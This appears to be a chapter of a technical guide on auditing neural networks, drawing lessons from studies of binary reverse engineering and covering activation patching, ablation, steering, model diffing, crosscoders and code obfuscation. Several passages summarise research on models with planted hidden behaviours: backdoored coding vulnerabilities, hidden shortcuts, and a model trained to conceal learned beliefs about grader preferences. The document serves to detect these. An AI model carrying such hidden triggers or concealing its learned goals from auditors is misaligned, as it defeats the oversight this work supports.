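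*A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, by Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, records how often experienced analysts form and test guesses. Twelve analysts searched a small binary for a way to unlock a device without permission, and were not allowed to run it. They made 263 remarks that proposed a guess and 145 that tested or assessed one. They may have tested more of their guesses than these counts suggest, because one check can settle several guesses and people don't say everything they think. The instructions described two normal ways to unlock the device, one involving a password and the other the time since the last password check. Starting the program with more than five arguments (extra pieces of input) also unlocked the device, and only four analysts found this flaw within two hours. The instructions may have drawn the others' attention away from the flaw, but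 the study had no comparison group without them.

This risk is probably greater for people who read neural networks, because evidence for a plausible guess is easy to find. The test with randomly chosen feature directions showed that a description can fit the data well even if the network doesn't use the feature.

Yona's remedy is to look for inputs that would distinguish between competing guesses. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that is active when a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb. It may represent refusal, or it may represent dangerous subjects. These invented prompts show which tests would help:

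| Prompt and response | If the feature represents refusal | If it represents danger |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb, refused | Active | Active |
| History of dynamite, answered | Inactive | Active |
| Full lyrics of a new song, refused | Active | Inactive |

An auditor who believes the first explanation will naturally think of more requests that the model refuses, and most of those will be dangerous. Hundreds of prompts like the one in the first row would seem to confirm the guess, but a single prompt like those in the other two rows could count against it.

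## The order of work: overview, scanning, experiment

An auditor has to find something to explain before testing two explanations against each other. Someone who has just opened an unfamiliar binary may not know which functions matter, let alone what to test in them. Two studies of reverse engineers, one based on interviews and one on recorded sessions, describe how people get from that point to a specific experiment, and how much of the binary they leave unread.

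### Sixteen engineers retrace their steps

Votipka and colleagues studied 16 reverse engineers selected from 68 volunteers. All 16 had at least three years of experience. They opened the tools they had originally used and repeated their work on a shared screen, including unsuccessful steps, while an interviewer with six years in the profession asked about each decision. Three participants whose work was confidential used practice programs instead.

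The researchers sorted what they saw into three phases:

| Phase | Starts with | Typical work | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | A broad goal, such as finding a vulnerability | List the program's text and system calls, run it once or twice | Parts that look worth a closer look |
| Scanning | One of those parts | Skim for beacons, follow a few paths | A specific question or guess |
| Experiment | That question | Run the program under chosen conditions | An answer, which leads back to scanning |

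Fifteen participants began by listing strings and system calls, and seven ran the program to see what it did. One of them saw a pop-up saying that the free version had limited features. The program had nowhere to enter a code, so he reasoned that it must check the licence over the internet. He searched the binary for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby. Five participants sometimes skipped the overview because it was obvious where the important behaviour began. Votipka and colleagues consider the overview phase special to reverse engineering, since a developer fixing a bug usually knows roughly where to look.

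When their experience didn't suggest where to look, participants used simple rules. One started with the largest functions. Another ignored any function that the program called from a hundred places, because it was probably an error check added by the compiler.

Scanning can settle a question without anyone understanding the whole function. One participant wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before writing anything to it. The function that was supposed to fill the memory had four paths, and he followed each one backwards from its end. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit before the read, so he dropped the idea.

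In the experiment phase, 13 participants ran the program under specific conditions, 12 of them in a debugger. Five changed the binary to force it down a particular path. Nine read some code line by line, either because there was little of it or because running the program would take too much preparation, as with the software of a cheap camera. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. One participant stopped reading a short function when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51 and had a variable called `hold`. He realised that the code represented a deck of cards in a poker game, which was all he needed to know.

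Participants moved from static methods to dynamic ones as their questions became narrower. One explained that it is hard to trace the flow of a complex program by reading its code, but a record of a run shows immediately which code the program reached. Switching meant extra work for 14 participants, who had to carry addresses or values between their tools by hand. One participant found the prospect "a little daunting" and stayed with static analysis.

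A re-enactment probably makes the work look tidier than it was. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, whereas the original work took several hours to weeks, and the participants already knew how it ended. The 50-line figure describes only what they did in front of the interviewer. The study also had no beginners and no measure of success, so it can't show that working in this order gives better results.

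### What experts skip

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) recorded people working on programs they had never seen. They built a website that looked like a normal disassembler but blurred every basic block except the one under the mouse, so they could time how long people looked at each block. Students from three universities and members of leading teams in security competitions took part, and 72 people finished both tasks, after a total of 16,325 minutes of work.

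Each task was to find the input that makes a small program print a success message. The first program was a server that printed the message when a third client connected. The second printed it when the user entered a sorted list of at least four numbers and chose the right option. Both programs contained functions irrelevant to the solution. The participants had only assembly code, with no decompiler, and could not run anything.

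| | 33 experts | 39 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both tasks | 92 min | 340 min |
| Blocks never opened, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Visits to blocks, counting repeats (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks visited only once | 28% | 10% |
| Blocks dismissed in one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |

Only 94 of the 155 blocks mattered for the solutions. Experts often recognised an irrelevant branch from its first blocks and did not open the rest. Novices tended to go through such branches before ruling them out, and kept returning to code they had already seen.

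The comparison has a serious weakness because Mantovani and colleagues counted as experts everyone who finished within 172 minutes, the time of the slowest participant who claimed to reverse engineer programs often. The difference in speed between the groups is therefore partly a result of this definition. Some of the difference in skipping may be too, because people who open fewer blocks finish sooner. Participants' own reports are better evidence that experience matters. Those who said they never reverse engineered programs took 301 minutes on average, compared with 86 for those who said they did so often.

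No particular route through the code was clearly faster. Most people in both groups started at the main function and worked forwards, though some experts began at the success message and worked backwards. A few novices, but no experts, went through the functions one after another regardless of how they were connected.

Earlier studies of source code had found that programmers look at about 70% of a program in the first 30% of their time. In the recordings, only 36% of the experts did this, compared with 69% of the novices, and the five fastest experts worked through the code at a steady pace. These results don't necessarily contradict the interviews about the overview phase, because the people Votipka and colleagues interviewed didn't start by skimming all the code either. They used lists of strings and calls to decide what to read. The blurred screen may also have discouraged skimming, and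 Mantovani and colleagues expect an initial survey to be more useful in larger programs.

### From one thought to the next

Bryant looked at the same kind of work in much finer detail by classifying 592 remarks that two engineers made while trying to find a valid serial number for a practice program. In the resulting model, a person sets a goal, plans how to reach it, acts, notices something, interprets it, updates what they know and forms a guess, which suggests the next goal. One engineer guessed that a library function returned the location of the text a user had typed. The engineer restarted the program, stopped it just after the call and found the text at that location. This led to the code that processed the serial number.

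The loop plausibly describes what happens within scanning and experiment, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither engineer finished the task. Bryant used a statistical test to argue that the engineers shared an underlying process, but the statistic grows as their patterns diverge, so its high value suggests that they differed.

### The phases applied to a network

Neither the interviews nor the recordings involved neural networks, so this translation is an inference:

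| Phase | In a binary | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Strings, system calls, a few ordinary runs | Tests of behaviour on varied prompts, the model's architecture, whatever its developer says about training |
| Scanning | Beacons and selected paths | Features active on revealing prompts, attribution graphs |
| Experiment | Debugger, altered binary | Activation patching, ablation, steering |

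A network has no list of strings or system calls, so the overview has to rely mostly on tests of behaviour. A useful overview might end with two nearly identical prompts, only one of which triggers the behaviour in question. The auditor can then compare the features active on each prompt while scanning, and use the same pair for experiments.

An attribution graph belongs to the scanning stage, even when it looks like a finished explanation, because it has gaps and the guesses drawn from it still need to be tested.

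The move from static to dynamic methods has no close equivalent in work on neural networks. A researcher has to run the model to see which features are active, so the work is largely dynamic from the start. This avoids the awkward change of tools that made some engineers hesitate, but it also makes it easy to start intervening before there is a question to answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory work, in which researchers change one component at a time across the whole model to find out which ones matter, from confirmatory work, in which they check whether a proposed mechanism accounts for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as everything the model holds at one layer, and moving to attention heads or neurons later.

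Large models have so many components that testing each one takes too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the output rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.8. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes between 1 and 3, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confirming the most promising candidates with real patching.

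### Activation patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model keeps the information that the Colosseum is in Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to explain the procedure, which can go as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
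3. Run it on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved version.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other components.

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next word fragment a score called a logit. The usual measure here is Rome's logit minus Paris's. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, gives a formula that puts the result on a convenient scale:

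patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the difference on the Colosseum prompt, and "corrupted" is the difference on the Louvre prompt. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Here is an invented example:

| Run | Rome | Paris | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
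| Louvre prompt | 7 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| Louvre prompt, head A patched | 11 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Louvre prompt, head B patched | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.43 |

Head A's score is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, and Rome now has a higher logit than the wrong answer. Patching head B only damaged the model's ability to name a city, lowering Rome's own logit from 7 to 5, yet it still scores 0.43. A patch that gives both answers equal logits will always score well above zero when the wrong answer's logit is much higher in the corrupted run, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's logit too. They prefer logits to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

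The direction of the patch matters. The procedure above, called denoising, tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, so the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and inserts activations from the Louvre prompt. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one has little effect because the other still works. Denoising one head has little effect when the model needs both, since the other is still corrupted.

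Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. Denoising one head raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any of the other 143 heads. Noising the same head lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. The opposite happened with nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name. Noising placed all nine in the top 26, but denoising placed only one there, because these heads help only when later heads can use their output.

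The choice of prompts can hide components too. The two rankings agreed more closely when the corrupted prompt swapped the names (a correlation of 0.92) than when it used three unrelated names (0.51). But a prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so patching from it reveals little about the heads that detect repetition, and four of the nine heads would drop out of the noising list.

### Ablation

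Ablation removes a component instead of giving it information from another prompt, so it is convenient when there is no obvious second prompt to use. The researcher measures the behaviour, runs the model again with the component's activations replaced by zeros or by their average over many prompts, and measures the difference.

The result is less specific for the same reason. Ablating a component on the Colosseum prompt could change the answer because the component identifies the landmark or because it records that the text is in English. Setting an activation to zero can also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Replacing the activation with an average is somewhat safer. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which changing the replacement reversed the ranking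 of methods for finding circuits.

Ablation can also make an important component look minor, because other components compensate for its loss. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

Ablating several components at once can give even stranger results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from a corrupted prompt, and the logit difference fell by 3.7. When they replaced only the 26 heads known to perform the task, it fell by about 4.8. The other heads helped the model when the 26 were intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 were replaced. Scores for individual heads would not have predicted this.

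### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text, as in the experiment with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from examples. To get it from examples, the researcher collects prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't, averages the activations for each group and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The researcher then adds a multiple of this direction, generates text and compares the result with the model's ordinary output.

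A good average result can hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews studies in which steering had the intended effect overall but no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Strong steering can also damage the text, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's comparison with random directions is useful here too.

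Failing to steer a model towards a concept doesn't prove that the model lacks it. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can represent a concept in a form that a simple difference of averages doesn't capture. So an auditor who tries to steer a model towards deception and sees no effect has learned little about whether the model represents deception.

### The right answer by the wrong route

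All three interventions put a network into states that ordinary inputs may never produce, where it may reach the expected answer by a route it doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by building hidden shortcuts into four language models. The shortcuts did nothing on any of the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Switching the shortcuts off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

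One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used a method that searches for the direction whose replacement best changes the answer. For three of the four kinds of shortcut, the shortcut supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of the method's successes. Checking whether the altered activations looked unusual didn't work as a safeguard. On this task, the interventions that relied on a shortcut tended to be closer to normal activations than the others.

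It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered models. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted version of the search on a grammar task. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss cases in which each neuron behaves normally but the combination is new. The danger seems greatest when a researcher optimises an intervention to produce a particular answer and then treats that answer as evidence.

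No single intervention is enough to establish a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the proposed circuit preserves it, and the effects hold on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated parts as a control. An auditor won't have time to do all this for every guess, which is a good reason to spend longer choosing which guesses to test.

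### A network with a hash function inside

The trading firm Jane Street once published a neural network, with all its weights, as a puzzle. The network output 0 for almost every input, and the firm suggested starting with the last two layers. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle, including the dead ends.

Alex started with a quick overview and saw that the weights were whole numbers. A person must have designed the network, since training would not have produced such weights. Following the hint, he then worked out that the last two layers compared 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For each pair, with *d* as the difference between the computed number and the stored one, they calculated:

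ReLU(*d* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*d*) + ReLU(*d* + 1)

If *d* is 0, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Any other whole number gives 0. For example, if *d* is 5, the result is 4 − 10 + 6 = 0. The network added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the output was 1 only if all 16 numbers matched.

Alex still had to find which input would produce the stored numbers. He plotted the widths of about 2,500 layers, saw that they had a lot of structure, and began to trace connections by hand. After several hours he had found no part he could understand. He then turned the network into a set of equations for a computer to solve, so that he wouldn't have to understand it. Many of its units only passed a value along, and by merging these and other redundant units he reduced the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000. The solver still didn't finish. A different kind of solver ran for a day and got stuck with 20,000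 variables.

After many days, Alex went back to the overview. He asked himself what would make a network a hard puzzle, and thought of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The plot of layer widths also repeated the same pattern 32 times. This suggested a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of numbers. To test the idea, he gave the network some text and computed several common hashes of the same text with ordinary software. He compared them with the values entering the network's final check and found that only MD5 matched.

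This one experiment achieved more than the days of tracing and solving before it, although Alex might not have thought of it without that work. The guess also relied on the network having a human designer, which a trained network lacks. Trained weights aren't whole numbers, so they would rarely allow such clean simplifications.

Alex discovered that the network didn't match MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters, where it gave wrong hashes. Hoping this would lead him to the answer, he spent two days matching neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. He reported this to Jane Street and learned that the bug was an accident. The work was careful and correct, but it didn't help answer his question.

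The solution was to guess the text. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space, so Alex could compute the MD5 hash of each candidate pair until one matched the stored numbers. He had tried this before with the 10,000 most common words, but none of the 100 million possible pairs matched because one of the words wasn't on his list.

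## Reading only what differs from a known version

Reverse engineers often compare unfamiliar code with a known version, as Alex did when he checked Jane Street's network against ordinary hashing software. To compare outputs, eight of the 16 people Votipka and colleagues interviewed rewrote code in a higher-level language, and five looked for a public implementation of an algorithm they suspected. The Blowfish check was one of these comparisons. A single matching output is strong evidence for a cipher, because almost any change to the algorithm would scramble the result. It is weaker evidence for code with special cases, such as the mishandling of long texts in Jane Street's network.

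The known version can also be an older release of the same program. A company that fixes a vulnerability may say little about it, but anyone with both binaries can look for the functions that changed. Defenders do this to check a fix, and attackers do it to learn how to break into machines that nobody has updated.

### Comparing two binaries

Tools such as BinDiff automate most of the comparison, which goes roughly like this:

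1. Match functions by name. The names of imported library functions usually survive even when all the others are gone.
2. Match other functions by structure, such as the number of basic blocks, jumps between blocks, and calls.
3. Use these matches to find more. If two matched functions each call one function that still has no partner, those two probably belong together.
4. Rank the functions with no partner and the pairs that differ, and read those first.

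Here is an invented example, an update to a small file server. The numbers in brackets count blocks, jumps and calls.

| Old version | New version | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| `recv` | `recv` | Name |
| `sub_401000` (12, 17, 6) | `sub_401000` (12, 17, 6) | Structure |
| `sub_401300` (4, 4, 2) | `sub_401300` (6, 7, 2) | `sub_401000` calls both straight after `recv` |
| `sub_401500` (7, 9, 0) | `sub_401520` (7, 9, 0) | Structure |

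Only the third pair differs in structure. The new version returns an error if a length is greater than 64. Since `recv` fetches data from the network, the old version probably copied network data of any length into a 64-byte space, a vulnerability the reader has found by reading one function.

Counting blocks would miss a patch that replaces `<=` with `<`, so the tool also has to compare the instructions within each pair. That comparison produces false differences. In the example, the last function moved by 32 bytes because the one before it grew, so every instruction that calls it now contains a different address, but a tool can easily ignore addresses.

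A change of compiler causes more trouble. The new compiler may choose other registers, reorder the blocks, or copy a small function into each of its callers, so that the function no longer appears in the list. Clang can replace a loop with a formula, which would look like a rewritten algorithm to someone whose older binary still had the loop. Hundreds of functions can appear to have changed when a programmer edited only one. If part of the program is open source, the reader can compile that part with both compilers to see how much the compiler alone changes.

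### Subtracting average activations

Model diffing is the same idea applied to neural networks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to the version control systems that let programmers review a change without rereading all the code. Model diffing suits audits because most audited models started as a base model that a developer then fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples). The developer normally still has the base model, and for many open models anyone can download it.

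Fine-tuning usually keeps the architecture, so each neuron in the new model corresponds to the one in the same position in the old model, and the matching steps are unnecessary. But fine-tuning can change almost every weight slightly, so there may be no unchanged parts to skip.

The simplest method runs both models on the same texts and averages the difference in their activations at one layer:

*δ* = average of (*h*_new − *h*_old)

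Suppose the old activations on two texts are (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the new ones are (1.5, 2.1) and (3.5, −0.1). The differences are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1), and their average, *δ*, is (0.5, 0). Averaging keeps the shift common to both texts and cancels the rest.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, applied this to the first five word fragments of 10,000 ordinary web texts. The researchers translated *δ* into words by inserting it into a prompt that repeats words and recording what the model produced next. They also used *δ* to steer the model. One small model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Although the web texts had not been chosen for any connection to cakes, its *δ* translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum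 physicist, it began a cake recipe.

The researchers tested 33 such model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. They asked GPT-5 to work out what each had learned. With the translated words, the steered text and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. With 50 questions but no information from the activations, it did so for 39%. It gave detailed descriptions for 30% of the models in the first case and 1% in the second.

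The traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along *δ* with the base model's values. All three models they tested then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text.

Training on varied data makes the model less likely to do this. When the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten cake-style training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so part of the trace may have disappeared along with the behaviour. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.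 The 91% result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial chatbot.

### Do traces survive realistic training?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training method from the strength of the behaviour. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military, using seven methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method altered some examples in the developer's own post-training data instead of adding a separate round of training at the end.

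Models trained this way were often harder to read than the others, and models that had picked up a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no training method consistently produced models that were easy or hard to read across quirks, base models and interpretability tools. A tool's success on one model organism is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, even if both behave alike.

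Artificial training doesn't always make a model easier to read, though. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models. Those trained on invented documents about cakes still had readable traces, scoring about 75 to 78% on a scale where 100% means none. But across the 19, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Clumsy training may damage a model in ways that hide its quirk, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

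A comparison of outputs seems to cope better with mixed data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) subtract the two models' logits for each possible next fragment *v*:

Δ(*v*) = logit_new(*v*) − logit_old(*v*)

At each position in a text, the method lists the 100 fragments whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each fragment appears across all the lists, which number 30,000 for 1,000 texts with 30 positions each. A fragment can stand out this way even if the model would almost never write it. The method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

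Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned 52 strange beliefs about what the models that grade AI answers prefer, and had then been trained to hide them. The top fragments included "chocolate", which matched the belief that graders like recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", which matched a belief about that programming language. In total, the top fragments related to at least a third of the beliefs, but the researchers had the list of beliefs when they made these connections. An auditor without the list who saw "chocolate" would know to ask the model about chocolate, but wouldn't know what it believed about it.

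The choice of text matters too. Colour words appeared only when the researchers switched to Spanish or multilingual text, because the relevant belief was about answers in Spanish. Similarly, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in models trained on a word-guessing game, prompts about the game shifted activations three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. An auditor who suspects a difference on some subject should therefore compare the models on text about that subject as well as on random web pages.

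### Crosscoders

An average gives one direction for everything that changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes into features. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one list of feature strengths *f* and two sets of directions:

*h*_old ≈ *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*_old

*h*_new ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + … + *c*_new

If only the new model uses a feature, its direction *a* in the old model should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this by comparing lengths:

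*R* = ½ × (1 + (‖*b*‖ − ‖*a*‖) / max(‖*a*‖, ‖*b*‖))

If *a* and *b* are equally long, *R* is 0.5, and the feature counts as shared. If *a* has length 0, *R* is 1, and the feature appears to be new. If *b* is twice as long as *a*, *R* is 0.75.

Many features with *R* near 1 turn out not to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low:

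penalty = *λ* × the sum of *f* × (‖*a*‖ + ‖*b*‖) over all features

Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the new model's activations but only 0.1 to the old model's, with *f* = 1 and *λ* = 0.3. Keeping the old model's direction at length 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Deleting it adds a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, so training deletes it, and the concept looks new even though the old model also had it. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

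The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the new model and a different feature for the same concept in the old one. The penalty is 2*λ* for one shared feature with two directions of length 1, and also 2*λ* for two separate features with one such direction each, so it does not push training toward the shared feature, which is the correct description.

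Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To detect both errors, they measured how strongly each apparently new feature was present in the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as new failed the test. A version without the penalty, called BatchTopK, largely avoided the problem. The features it marked as new included several related to refusal and one that was active when the user said something false.

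The researchers then added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. For the first few word fragments of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest *R* closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Over full answers, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it did reconstruct.

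BatchTopK still has trouble with narrow fine-tuning, because a rare change does little to the total error and common shared features take up the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved features for the changes and added a term to the loss:

extra loss = ‖(*h*_new − *h*_old) − the sum of *f* × (*b* − *a*)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features. In all ten model organisms, this method found at least one feature that matched the planted behaviour and affected it when used for steering. Older crosscoders did so in four to six of the ten. By default the training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but leaving it out made little difference.

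Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every *R* lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't detect changes where there are none. This is an easy test, like comparing a binary with itself rather than with a build of the same source from another compiler. Two training runs on the same data differ if they start from different random seeds. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) counts a difference between the base and fine-tuned models only if it exceeds that variation. An auditor who can't repeat the training can't measure this variation directly.

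### When a comparison is worth making

The auditor needs an earlier version of the model, though not necessarily the latest one. For five models with planted false facts, GPT-5 did about as well when the researchers subtracted the original base model as when they subtracted the chat model made from it. Stage-wise diffing, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, requires the training data as well as the two models. It isolated features linked to the planted coding vulnerabilities in Hubinger and colleagues' models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for the main directions in the difference between two sets of weights, and suggests that the same analysis might work on the new weights alone.

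Comparing outputs alone can still reveal visible changes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had language models describe the differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They found an undocumented change in style and confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the same approach missed a planted assumption that the user was female, because the model hardly ever expressed it in the answers they collected.

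The change should also be small or concentrated on one subject. A model from another developer differs everywhere, like a second program written for the same job. Jiralerspong and Bricken still got useful results from such a pair by reserving features for each model. They found one in Alibaba's Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese government positions, and one in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism. In tests on artificial data, this method recovered more of the true differences but usually produced more false ones, so an auditor would have more candidates to check.

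The hardest condition to verify is that the behaviour was absent from the base model. Kassem and colleagues found features that made fine-tuned models give harmful advice, and steering the base models along the same directions had the same effect. Fine-tuning had apparently made an existing tendency easier to trigger. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning mostly reused or strengthened mechanisms the model already had. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

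In such cases, comparing the two models may lead to the trigger, but most of the mechanism lies in what they share. Similarly, when a software update switches on a dormant function, the two versions may differ by a single byte, while the function is identical in both. And if the base model already flattered its users and fine-tuning didn't change that, subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned one removes all sign of the flattery, just as a vulnerability present in both versions of a binary never appears among the changed functions.

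## Code and networks that resist reading

The methods described so far assume that nobody has tried to prevent analysis. But companies obfuscate software to protect licence checks or to stop players cheating, and malware authors do it to slow down analysts. Obfuscation makes code harder to understand without changing what it does. It mostly delays analysis, because a determined reader usually succeeds in the end. The delay can still be enough, since an attack that takes two weeks is useless if the company replaces its game client every week.

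Each kind of obfuscation takes away a different aid to reading:

| Method | What it does | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Turns `fuel` into something like `var_3f` | Names, and the chance to search for them |
| Data encoding | Builds text only as the program runs, or merges two variables into one | Searchable strings, variables with one meaning |
| Misleading branches | Adds code that never runs | A quick way to tell which code matters |
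| Flattening | Cuts a function into blocks and lets a central loop pick the next one | Recognisable loops and conditionals |
| Packing | Compresses or encrypts the program until it starts | Almost everything visible without running it |

Renaming makes little difference to a C binary that has already lost its names, but compiled Java normally keeps the names of classes, methods and fields.

A misleading branch needs a condition that seems to depend on the data but always has the same result. Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, explain a common one, which appears here in a made-up piece of a racing game:

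```c
if (v * (v - 1) % 2 == 0)
    fuel = fuel - 1;
else
    fuel = fuel * laps + 7;
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the last line never runs. A reader who misses this has to make sense of both lines.

### Renamed identifiers and added branches

In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) tested renaming and misleading branches on 74 students at four universities. The students worked on decompiled Java code from a racing game and a chat program, each just over 1,000 lines long. Adding the misleading branches more than tripled the code's length. In each of two sessions, a student answered two questions about one of the programs, such as which lines count the laps, and then made two changes, such as giving the car unlimited fuel. The students could run the programs and use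 a debugger.

Three of the five experiments compared obfuscated code with clear code. In each pair of figures below, the one for clear code comes first:

| | Correct changes | Minutes per correct answer | Minutes per correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 master's students | 83%, 40% | 7.4, 19.0 | 11.4, 14.8 |
| Renaming, 22 PhD students | 87%, 60% | 4.8, 12.5 | 4.5, 9.9 |
| Branches, 16 master's students | 66%, 79% | 4.2, 5.2 | 5.6, 8.6 |

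Renaming more than doubled the time students took to answer questions correctly and made their changes to the code fail more often, though they still answered about as many questions correctly. The only significant effect of the added branches was that correct changes took about 50% longer. These times exclude students who failed, so they may understate the delay.

The students' questionnaires suggest why renaming did more harm. They had trouble finding the right place in the renamed code, but few had trouble understanding or changing it once they were there. In the code with added branches, they could still find the right place by its names and ignore most of the rest.

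The other two experiments compared the two methods directly, but their results were less clear. Bachelor's students took 33 minutes per correct answer with renaming and 18 with branches, while a group of master's students took about the same time with both.

The comparison also left out an important effect of misleading branches. The available tools added them to compiled code and made decompilers fail, so Ceccato and colleagues added them to the source instead to give the students something to read. A real attacker might have had to deal with the decompiler's failure first.

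Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking using another task. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, they asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of functions without running them. The original functions had fewer than 15 lines, and even the clear versions had neutral function names.

| Version | Correct in JavaScript | Correct in Python |
|---|---|---|
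| Original | 43% | 38% |
| Uninformative names | 21% | 53% |
| Misleading names | 26% | 50% |
| Altered control flow | 26% | 43% |
| Uninformative names and altered control flow | 16% | 48% |

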